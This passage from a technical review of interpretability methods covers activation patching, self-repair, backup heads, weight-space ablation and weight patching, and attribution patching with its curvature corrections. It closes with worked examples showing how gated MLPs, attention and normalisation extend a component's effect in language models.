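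In a second experiment, Yavuz used interventions to select neurons. The questions had two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each of 11 questions that Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly, Yavuz chose 12 neurons by patching in activations from the simpler question about the main character. Patching all 12 made the model rank the intermediate step above the correct answer in 10 of the 11 cases, and in 9 its written answer began with the intermediate step. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

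Yavuz also used zero ablation to choose a second set of 12 neurons for each question. Across Qwen3-1.7B and two other small models, patching the first set raised the logit of the intermediate step by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer by 3.7. Zeroing the second set lowered the correct answer's logit by 5.4 but raised the intermediate step's by only 2.7, and by 0.5 in Qwen3-1.7B. When asked where the painter of the *Mona Lisa* was born, Qwen3-1.7B began its answer with "Leonardo da Vinci" under patching and answered "France" under zeroing. Yavuz doesn't report how many neurons the two sets share, so they may overlap.

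Part of the patching effect came from disruption. In Qwen3-1.7B, patching in activations from the matching simpler question lowered the margin by 152 per cent of its original size, enough to reverse it. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered it by 85 per cent, but that estimate is very uncertain because there were so few questions.

### Self-repair

The total effect of an ablation includes how later components respond to it. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensated for an ablated one, which they called the Hydra effect. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the top token's logit after they ablated an earlier one. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less when the ablation had already reduced it. For ablations around layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from these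 MLPs. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the experiment from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They defined

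self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. It occurred when many heads in later layers were ablated, in several model families, but the amount varied too much from token to token for a fixed correction to work. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the loss, so the ablation raised the correct token's logit.

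Some self-repair needs no response from any head or MLP. The last normalisation step divides the stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scale fell on every token under zero ablation but on 91 per cent of them under resampling.

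In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat every ablation as one point on a dose line. They argue that apparent self-repair is the release of an opposing influence that was active all along.

### Redundant components

In GPT-2 small, three mover heads do much of the copying of the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating all three lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

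A backup component can be impossible to detect while the network is intact. Suppose the output is P + (1 − P) × B, where B is the backup to P and both have an activation of 1. Removing B doesn't change the output, and the gradient with respect to B is zero because 1 − P = 0. A component with no connection to the output would give the same two results. But if P is removed, B produces the whole output. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single ablation in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

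Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. However, the method requires a researcher to know the main components already. When they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. In 12 tests on other sets of heads, the rank correlation between their score and how much each head contributed to the repair averaged only 0.12.

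Heads labelled as backups don't all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the heads most similar to the movers had about the same noising effect with or without the movers present. Another head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 without the movers, and one head went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

Redundancy also limits patching, which can show that a set of neurons is sufficient to flip a model's preference without showing that any of them is necessary. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron patching group. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to flip Qwen3-1.7B's preference. For 3 of the 10 questions that the full group flipped in Qwen3-1.7B, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the preference alone. The same was true for 7 of 10 questions in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

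### States the network never reaches

A patched run combines one component's activation from one input with everything else from another. If the network would never produce that combination by itself, its response is weak evidence of how it normally operates. Matched prompts reduce the problem because most of the signals still agree, but Li and Janson note that someone has to design the pairs for each task, and that some tasks may have no suitable pairs.

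The risk is greater when an experimenter patches a direction that cuts across several neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations (2, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 0) on the corrupted one, and only the second neuron is connected to the output. Patching either neuron alone has no effect, since the first is disconnected and the second has the same activation on both prompts. Suppose the experimenter instead patches the direction (1, 1). The clean activations have a component of (1, 1) along it and the corrupted ones have none, so the patched state is (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1). The second neuron is now at −1, a value neither prompt produces, and the output changes.

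Khemais notes that earlier researchers showed patching can flip a real model's behaviour through a direction that the undisturbed model doesn't use. The second neuron in the example is like source A from the start of this report, which had a large weight but no activation. Forcing such a component to activate makes its unused weight look influential.

### What patching one component at a time can miss

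Researchers who describe circuits usually reuse effects measured on single components. If patching head B changes the margin by 0.5, they assume that B would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head A. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one head at a time generally can't test this assumption.

Let a and b stand for the outputs of A and B, each reduced to one number, and suppose that B normally follows A according to b = ma + c. Patching A makes B recompute, so the pair stays on that line. Patching B leaves A at its clean value a₀. The output might contain an extra term proportional to

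(a − a₀)(b − ma − c),

but this term is zero in every state that either patch reaches. With m = 1 and c = a₀ = 0, the term is a(b − a). Patching A to 2 also moves b to 2, which gives 2 × 0 = 0. Patching B to 3 leaves a at 0, which again gives 0. Only patching both, to a = 2 and b = 3, reveals the term's value of 2.

The number of hidden terms grows quickly with the number of components. A cubic formula in two variables has 10 coefficients, and patching one site at a time can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30 per cent of the formula's degrees of freedom undetermined. With five components, patching can determine only 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, which leaves 71 per cent undetermined. These figures assume that the components affect each other linearly. If one affects another through a softmax or a gate, the states lie on a curve that no polynomial fits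 exactly, so no such term is completely hidden.

In trained models there was some evidence, but it was weak. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of them, the mean square of the hidden term was more than ten times as large when they patched both sites as when they patched one.

They also tested directly whether an effect carries over. Let Y(u, v) be the margin when A has the replacement output u and B has the replacement output v, with 0 standing for the clean output. The contrast

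Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

is zero if B's effect is the same before and after the change to A. For inhibition heads and mover heads in GPT-2 small, the contrast was typically 2.6 per cent of the mover's usual effect, although in the median run its largest value was 17 per cent. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small contrasts, by both of the measures fixed in advance. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory, because numerical noise prevented a comparison with control heads.

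This doesn't contradict the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for mover heads. They changed the whole prompt around the patched head, whereas Kadu and colleagues changed one other head. Kadu and colleagues also fixed the mover's output themselves, so they didn't test how inhibition heads change what the mover writes.

### Interventions on the parameters

Researchers can also change the weights and run the modified network. In weight-space ablation, they remove a direction from a component's weight matrix. If an attention head has output matrix W and passes it the vector a, then removing the unit direction u from the matrix's input side changes what the head writes by exactly

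−(Wu) × (u · a).

Khemais proves that, for a single component on a given input, weight-space ablation is equivalent to removing the same direction from the head's activation and letting the rest of the network recompute. In five small transformers, the results of the two procedures never differed by more than eight millionths of a logit. Weight-space ablation therefore has the same problems with self-repair and redundancy as ordinary ablation, but the weight edit applies to every input the model receives from then on.

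The small transformers had to look up a value by its key. A marker showed whether the next token was the key itself or a code for it. In one model, ablating a single head made the network treat plain keys as codes on 93 per cent of the test inputs, while it still handled codes correctly. When the MLP in the same layer was ablated too, the network instead treated codes as plain keys on 98 per cent of inputs and handled plain keys correctly. One could not have predicted the effect of the larger ablation from that of the smaller one. In another model, patching one MLP flipped the answer 85 per cent of the time, but the network still answered 57 per cent of inputs correctly after the corresponding weights were ablated.

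Weight patching copies parameters between two models with the same architecture. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, take a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. They copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model, keep the input the same, and compute

effect = (F of the patched base model − F of the base model) / (F of the trained model − F of the base model),

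averaged over inputs. F measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer matches a direction associated with following instructions. A score of 1 means that the copied weights close the whole gap between the models. For a neuron, they copy both read vectors and the write vector; for a head, they copy the query and output matrices. Copying the weights of every neuron in turn would cost too much, so they screen neurons with a gradient-based estimate.

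Copying weights between models, rather than activations, is meant to separate components that produce a signal from those that pass it on. Suppose further training changes only neuron A's weights, which raises its activation from 0 to 1, and a later neuron B triples what it receives from A. Copying B's activation from the trained model into the base model restores the full signal. Copying B's weights has no effect, because they are the same in both models and A's activation is still 0. Copying A's weights does restore the full signal. Sun and colleagues found likely sources of the instruction signal in shallow layers, with attention heads in the middle layers collecting and routing it. But a component can score highly only if further training changed its weights, so the method can't identify components that were already important in the base model. The score also measures an internal direction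 rather than the model's answers.

Both of these methods act on weights but measure influence by running the network, so their results depend on the inputs and the output measure, as those of activation patching do. For example, deleting the weight of source A changes nothing on an input where A is inactive, however large the weight is.

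## How attribution patching approximates patching and where it errs

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every component it tests. That is manageable for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, but Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a single 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once.

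### One backward pass for all components

The gradient of the output measure with respect to an activation is a slope. It gives the change in the output per unit of activation, for a very small change. Backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, can compute this slope for every activation in the network in a single backward pass. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed multiplying it by the change that a patch would make:

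estimate = gradient · (patched activation − original activation).

If the activation is a vector, such as a head's output, the dot stands for a dot product. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all activations.
2. Run a backward pass from the output measure on the prompt that the patch would alter.
3. For each component, multiply the gradient by the difference between the two stored activations.

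A gradient from the corrupted run estimates the denoising effect, and one from the clean run estimates the noising effect. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching when applied to every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt.

Attribution patching uses more information than weight reading but less than intervention. In a network without nonlinear parts, the gradient would be the sum of the virtual weights along every path from the component to the output, and it would be the same for every input. In a transformer, the gradient also depends on which neurons are active, where the heads attend and how normalisation scales the residual stream. The weights alone don't determine these, so attribution patching has to run the model. However, it never runs the model with the patched activation. It assumes that the gradient stays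 constant between the original activation and the patched one.

Attribution patching's linear estimates are also additive, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. The scores therefore can't reveal whether two heads can compensate for each other. Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, then testing them with slower experiments.

### The error formula

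Let M(a) be the output measure when a component has activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch makes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the true effect as

M(a + δ) − M(a) = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The first term on the right is the estimate, and the other two are its error. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. It has one row and one column for each entry of the activation. The product δᵀHδ is a single number, the curvature in the direction of the patch, and it is zero if the output changes linearly in that direction. M includes every computation between the component and the output, so H depends on every later activation function, softmax and normalisation step.

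Doubling the patch δ doubles the estimate but quadruples the curvature term. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how fast the curvature changes, so this upper limit grows eightfold.

For example, suppose M = a³ and a patch raises a from 1 to 2. The true change is 8 − 1 = 7. The slope at 1 is 3, so attribution patching estimates a change of 3. The second derivative at 1 is 6, so the curvature term is ½ × 6 × 1² = 3, and the remainder is 1.

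### Where the slope misleads

Saturation is one common cause of large errors. When only one key changes, that key's attention weight is an S-shaped function of its score, nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 6 above the point where the weight would be 0.5, so the weight is 0.998. A patch that lowers the score by 8 reduces the weight to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −0.02. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys with large effects but low estimates, often where patching changed the attention weights a lot. Attribution patching can miss an influence in the same way when a neuron's gate is closed.

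When a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, they partly cancel, so a small error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, as −9.9, reduces the estimated total to 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Attribution patching can overestimate an effect when activations are multiplied together. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an input of 3 feeds both a query, with weight 4, and a key, with weight 5. The attention score is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting the input to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient estimate is 360 because it counts this drop twice, once through the query and once through the key. The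 score is 20 times the square of the input, so the curvature term is ½ × 40 × 3² = 180, which equals the overestimate.

Edin and colleagues also describe softmax redistribution. Suppose that three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Lowering the first position's score moves attention to the second position, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. The gradient for the score of position j is

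s_j × Σ s_k (g_j − g_k),

where s_k is the attention weight on position k, g_k is the output's sensitivity to that weight, and the sum runs over the other positions. It is zero here because the first two positions have the same sensitivity and the third has no weight. Only lowering both scores changes the output. Strictly speaking, attribution patching makes no error in this case, because patching either score alone has no effect either.

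Nanda found that attribution patching approximates activation patching decently for small activations, such as head outputs, but badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at a position.

Circuits that researchers assemble from gradient scores can inherit these errors. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested a version of attribution patching that scores connections instead of components. The smallest circuit it found that included at least 90 per cent of the components in the known name-completion circuit had a faithfulness of 0 per cent, where faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that a circuit reproduces by itself. On a grammar task, another gradient-based circuit performed poorly, probably because it lacked one crucial connection, from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

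### Repairs that change the gradient

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, handles saturation and cancellation separately. For saturation, it computes the attention weights that each patched query or key would produce, and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. In the example above, it would start from the true change of −0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

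To reduce errors from cancellation, AtP\* runs one backward pass per layer. Each pass blocks the gradient through a different layer, which removes the indirect effects through that layer. AtP\* then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so a component whose effects nearly cancel in the ordinary estimate usually gets a higher score. This helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

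Kramár and colleagues advise checking the highest-ranked components with actual patching. This exposes components whose estimates are too high, but not those the ranking missed. To limit the risk of missing a large effect, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them. Their tests, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, compared rankings rather than the sizes of the estimates.

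Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the gradient at several points between the original activation and the patched one. In the cubic example, the slope rises from 3 to 12 and averages 7, the true change. With enough points, the result for a single component approaches its exact patching effect. But using ten points for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task.

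Circuit-finding methods usually avoid this extra computation by moving all components along their paths together. This takes only one pass per point, but the scores then mix each component's own effect with its interactions. *EAP-GP* (2025) adjusts the path to reduce saturation. On a task about countries and capitals, with 99.2 per cent of connections removed, the circuits scored 44 per cent with plain gradients, 75 per cent with integrated gradients and 83 per cent with the adjusted path. On name completion at about the same sparsity, the scores were much closer, at 56, 60 and 61 per cent.

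*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses two forward passes and one backward pass, as attribution patching does, but changes the rules of the backward pass. It treats the normalisation factor and the attention weights as constants. For an activation function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope, and at a gate it halves the gradient to prevent double counting. On 100 name-completion prompts, the correlation with activation patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

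RelP's gains were smaller for attention outputs. If RelP treats attention weights as constant, it gives no credit to an influence that works only by changing where a head attends. It also requires researchers to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, instead tries to estimate what would happen if several attention scores changed together. During the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax with a flatter distribution, so positions with similar values cancel less completely. It also holds the normalisation factor constant and halves the gradient at products. GIM outperformed existing methods on a public benchmark for finding circuits. But Zhang and Wang found it estimated the effects of single heads significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. This result counts less against GIM than it might seem to, because GIM is designed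 to estimate joint effects and the comparisons used patching one head at a time as the reference.

### Correcting for the curvature of the whole network

Zhang and Wang first tested whether the nonlinearity at the patched component explains the error. A neuron's local curvature is the second derivative of its activation function. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. The error therefore depends mostly on how the downstream network responds, which cannot be determined from the neuron's own activation function.

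Some local repairs still help. In a comparison on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang's own implementation of AtP\* lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent, but only from 35.2 to 33.8 per cent for neurons patched before their activation function.

Their correction adds the curvature term to the estimate:

corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The correction needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, not the full matrix H, which would be far too large to compute for many components. One backward pass computes the gradient, and a second differentiates the dot product of the gradient and δ. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for plain attribution patching.

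If the patch is large, the remainder can still be larger than the estimate. A multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at each one, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². In the cubic example, where the exact value is 7, one step gives 6 and five steps give 6.96.

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured effects on the log-probability of the correct next token, then calculated the error for the five components with the largest true effects as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name-completion prompts differed by a swap of names, while most other tests replaced one token with a random one.

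| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

On Pythia-410M's name prompts, the patches were so large that the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps brought the error only slightly below its original level. Integrated gradients did no better, with an error of 18.47 per cent at 35 points. Both methods should approach the true effect as the steps become finer, so the error formula doesn't explain why so much error remained. On factual prompts, about half of the range or more was still missing after five steps in both larger models.

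The ranking of individual heads can matter more than the average error. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11, counting from zero) had the seventh-largest true effect on the name prompts, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who followed up only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, although more than 60 per cent of the original shortfall remained.

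### Knowing which estimates to distrust

Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, the size of the curvature term relative to the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|).

A score near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, while a score of 1 means the omitted term is as large as the estimate. L4H11 scored 1.32. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of those had errors that large.

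On GPT-2 small's name prompts, correcting only components with a score above 0.1 reportedly gave 97 per cent of the full improvement with 28 per cent of the compute. This saving is doubtful for the one-step correction, because the score contains the same curvature term, so computing the score exactly already does the work of computing the correction. The score is more useful for deciding which components to give a multi-step correction or a real patch.

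Keeping compute low on large models also depends on processing all components in the same backward passes. A Hessian-vector product for many components at once includes terms for their interactions, whereas the effect of patching one component depends only on its own curvature. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their correction can't establish whether a circuit is complete.

Another way to find the errors is to measure some of them. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. They patch a small representative sample of components and add its median error to the estimates for the unmeasured ones. They use the remaining measurements to patch the components with the largest estimates. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, the average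 error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

The correction needs a representative sample of components. Taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead increased the overall error in eight of nine settings. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, but not reliably enough for corrections learned on earlier prompts to work on every task. These corrections reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completion in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52 per cent on name completion in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B.

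### Weight gradients, ablation and generalisation

Some researchers use gradient size alone to measure importance, especially when deciding which parts of a network to remove. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared this measure with ablation in small transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences of 3 to 7 integers. Each model had 16 attention heads and 4 MLPs. Ye tested the models on sequences of 8 to 11 integers, so good performance required generalising to longer sequences than those in training.

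Ye ranked components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, without multiplying it by a change in activation as attribution patching does. Ye then compared this ranking with the accuracy lost when mean ablation removed each component. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where individual models ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. In sorting models, gradients tended to overrate heads in the second layer and underrate heads in the last.

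Redundancy explains part of the mismatch. In the sorting models, ablating one of the overrated components reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but ablating all of a model's overrated components together reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. That ratio overstates the interaction because it compares the joint loss with the average loss for one component rather than with the sum of the individual losses.

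The removal tests gave mixed results. For reversal, ablating the two most underrated components lowered accuracy by 36.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the two most overrated. For sorting, ablating the underrated pair lowered accuracy by less than ablating the overrated pair (13.9 points compared with 25.4), though the results varied widely between models.

Training loss and generalisation can also give different rankings. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient on the training data is zero for every weight, including weights that the network can't work without. Ye avoided this problem by computing the gradients on the longer sequences, where the models still made mistakes. But those gradients measure how changing each weight would alter the loss there, not which components already produce the correct answers. The outcome measures also differ, since the loss changes with the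 probability of each token, while Ye's accuracy measure counts a sequence as wrong if any number in it is wrong. A low correlation may therefore reflect the choice of outcome as well as the failure of a linear estimate.

The study tests weight gradients in small models, so its correlations don't measure the accuracy of attribution patching in language models. However, in a preliminary check on one trained model, Ye found a correlation of −0.445 between the gradient and activation patching rankings.

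## How gates, attention and normalisation extend a component's reach

A transformer multiplies activations by each other at the gates of its MLP neurons and in its attention heads. Before each block, it also divides the residual stream by a number that depends on everything in the stream. A component can therefore have a large effect on the output by changing a factor that multiplies what other components have written, even if its own connection to that factor is weak. If the transformer only added vectors, the component's effect would be its activation multiplied by a sum of virtual weights.

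### What an input to the gate controls

A gated neuron's activation is

y = φ(g) × u,

where g is the gate reading, u is the other reading (often called the value) and φ is the gate's activation function. If a small change in the stream moves the two readings by dg and du, the product rule gives

dy = φ′(g) × u × dg + φ(g) × du.

The neuron multiplies a change in the value u by φ(g), which depends on how far the gate is open. It multiplies a change in the gate reading g by the slope φ′(g) and by all of u, including what other components contributed to u.

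For example, suppose the gate uses ReLU, and two sources a and b feed the neuron as follows:

g = −0.4 + 0.5b

u = 8 + 2a

If a and b are both 1, then g is 0.1 and u is 10, so the output is 1.0.

| Change | g | u | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | – |
| Remove a (weight 2) | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Remove b (weight 0.5) | −0.4 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Remove both | −0.4 | 8 | 0 | 1.0 |

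Source b's weight is a quarter of a's, but removing b reduces the output five times as much as removing a. Most of that reduction is the loss of the constant 8, which b has no connection to. If b is 0, the gate closes and the output is 0 whatever the value of a.

Gradients also give poor estimates of b's effect. With both sources present, the output's slope with respect to b is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the estimated drop in output from removing b is 5. The actual drop is only 1.0, because the gate closes once b has fallen by 0.2, and reducing b further has no effect. If the slope is measured with b removed, both it and the estimate are 0. The curvature correction from the previous section wouldn't help, since a ReLU is straight everywhere except at its corner.

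Even the sign of a gate connection can mislead. The weight from b to the gate is positive, and b raises the output when u is 10. If u were −10, b would lower the output by the same amount.

### Smooth gates and thresholds

The SwiGLU neurons in many current models use Swish instead of ReLU:

Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^−g).

Unlike ReLU, it is slightly negative for negative readings, with a minimum of about −0.28 when g is near −1.3. With the same two sources, the neuron now behaves as follows:

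| Quantity | ReLU gate | Swish gate |
|---|---|---|
| Output with a = b = 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Loss from removing a | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Loss from removing b | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| Gradient estimate of the loss from removing b, with b present | 5.00 | 2.75 |
| The same estimate with b absent | 0.00 | 1.53 |
| Loss from removing a when b = 0 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

Removing b now lowers the output about twenty times as much as removing a, because the output falls to −1.61 instead of stopping at zero. The gradient estimates are more accurate than before because the slope changes gradually. If b is absent, removing a raises the output, which is why the figure in the last row is negative. Gerstner and Schütze describe the same reversal in the class they call conditional enrichment neurons. When the gate reading is slightly negative, these neurons weaken the direction they normally strengthen.

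Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the corresponding derivative for a whole SwiGLU layer. In this section's terms, it is

J = W_out × [diag(φ(g)) × W_value + diag(φ′(g) × u) × W_gate],

where each W is one of the layer's three weight matrices and "diag" means that each neuron has its own factor. J gives the effective connection strengths for small changes on one particular input. It mixes the value weights and the gate weights in proportions that depend on that input.

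A gate also lets many weak connections have a large combined effect. Suppose 100 sources each connect to a neuron's gate with a weight of 0.05 and have an activation of 0 or 1. The gate reading starts at −4, and u is fixed at 10.

| Active sources | Gate reading | Output | Effect of one more source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −0.72 | −0.03 |
| 40 | −2 | −2.38 | −0.04 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | +0.26 |
| 100 | 1 | 7.31 | – |

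Switching on any one source while the others are off lowers the output by about 0.03. Adding up 100 such effects would predict a fall of 2.7, but switching on all 100 raises the output by 8.0. Single ablations overestimate the combined effect. Removing one source while the others are active lowers the output by 0.46, which would suggest that removing all 100 lowers it by 46 rather than 8.0.

A diagram of this neuron's inputs that left out every weight below 0.1 would omit all 100 sources. Whether that matters depends on how often the sources are active together.

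Choosing the next token also acts as a threshold. Jaca and colleagues added tiny random changes to a prompt's embeddings in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and always picked the highest-scoring token. Typically, the changed and unchanged runs produced identical text at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Once the disturbance changed a single token, the two texts diverged quickly. About 10 per cent of pairs didn't follow this pattern.

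### Gates in trained models

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The size of each number moves the residual stream along a separate direction, and by layer 14 both directions are present at the second number's position. Neurons in that layer's gated MLP respond only within limited ranges, for example when the two numbers are close together. Hindupur and colleagues attribute these limits to the gates. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local responses into a comparison that works over the whole range.

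The researchers used attribution patching to rank the 37,888 neurons in the two layers by importance, once for changes to the first number and once for changes to the second. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were in the top 20 both times. When they patched the two number directions but held these 12 neurons at their original values, the patch changed the model's answer much less often.

They then scored all 36 connections from the six layer 14 neurons to the six layer 15 neurons in two ways:

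- The causal edge is the shift in the later neuron's activation when only the earlier neuron takes its value from the other prompt. They express it in units of the later neuron's usual variation over 1,500 prompts.
- The virtual weight is the cosine between the earlier neuron's write vector and the later neuron's gate vector, with the fixed normalisation factors folded in.

Hindupur and colleagues plot the two sets of scores side by side but don't report a correlation or say whether the scores agree. Such a comparison would have directly tested how well gate weights predict causal edges, but without it the question remains open.

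Even a poor match would have several possible explanations. By the product rule, if the earlier neuron's activation changes by a small amount Δn, the later neuron's activation changes by about

Δn × [φ′(g) × u × gate weight + φ(g) × value weight].

The published cosines cover only the gate weight and omit the lengths of the two vectors. The causal edges also include effects that pass through layer 15's attention block, which lies between the two sets of neurons.

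Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used intervention to separate the gate from the value. The study compared pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". At each layer, Vicidomini took the main direction along which the stream differs between paired sentences and measured how well it separates true sentences from false ones. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one (0.5 is chance).

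In each model, the AUC peaked at some layer and then fell, and the MLPs caused much of the fall. In Llama-3.2-1B, the AUC three layers after the peak was 0.551, but it was 0.744 when Vicidomini removed the output of the MLPs in those three layers. Removing the MLP outputs raised the AUC in all nine models in this test.

An MLP can treat the two sentences differently because its gates differ, because its values differ, or both. If G is the gate factor φ(g), the difference between a neuron's activations on the true and the false sentence splits exactly into two parts:

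G_true × u_true − G_false × u_false = (G_true − G_false) × mean u + mean G × (u_true − u_false).

For example, if G = 3 and u = 4 on the true sentence, and G = 1 and u = 2 on the false one, the difference in Gu is 12 − 2 = 10. The gate term is 2 × 3 = 6 and the value term is 2 × 2 = 4.

Vicidomini then removed one source of difference at a time. A gate freeze sets every gate factor in the three layers to its mean over the two sentences, so only the values can differ between them. A value freeze does the reverse. The table shows how much each freeze raised the AUC.

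| Model | Gate freeze | Value freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.040 | +0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.008 | +0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.028 | +0.123 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.056 | +0.122 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +0.045 | +0.114 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.032 | +0.068 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +0.113 | +0.103 |

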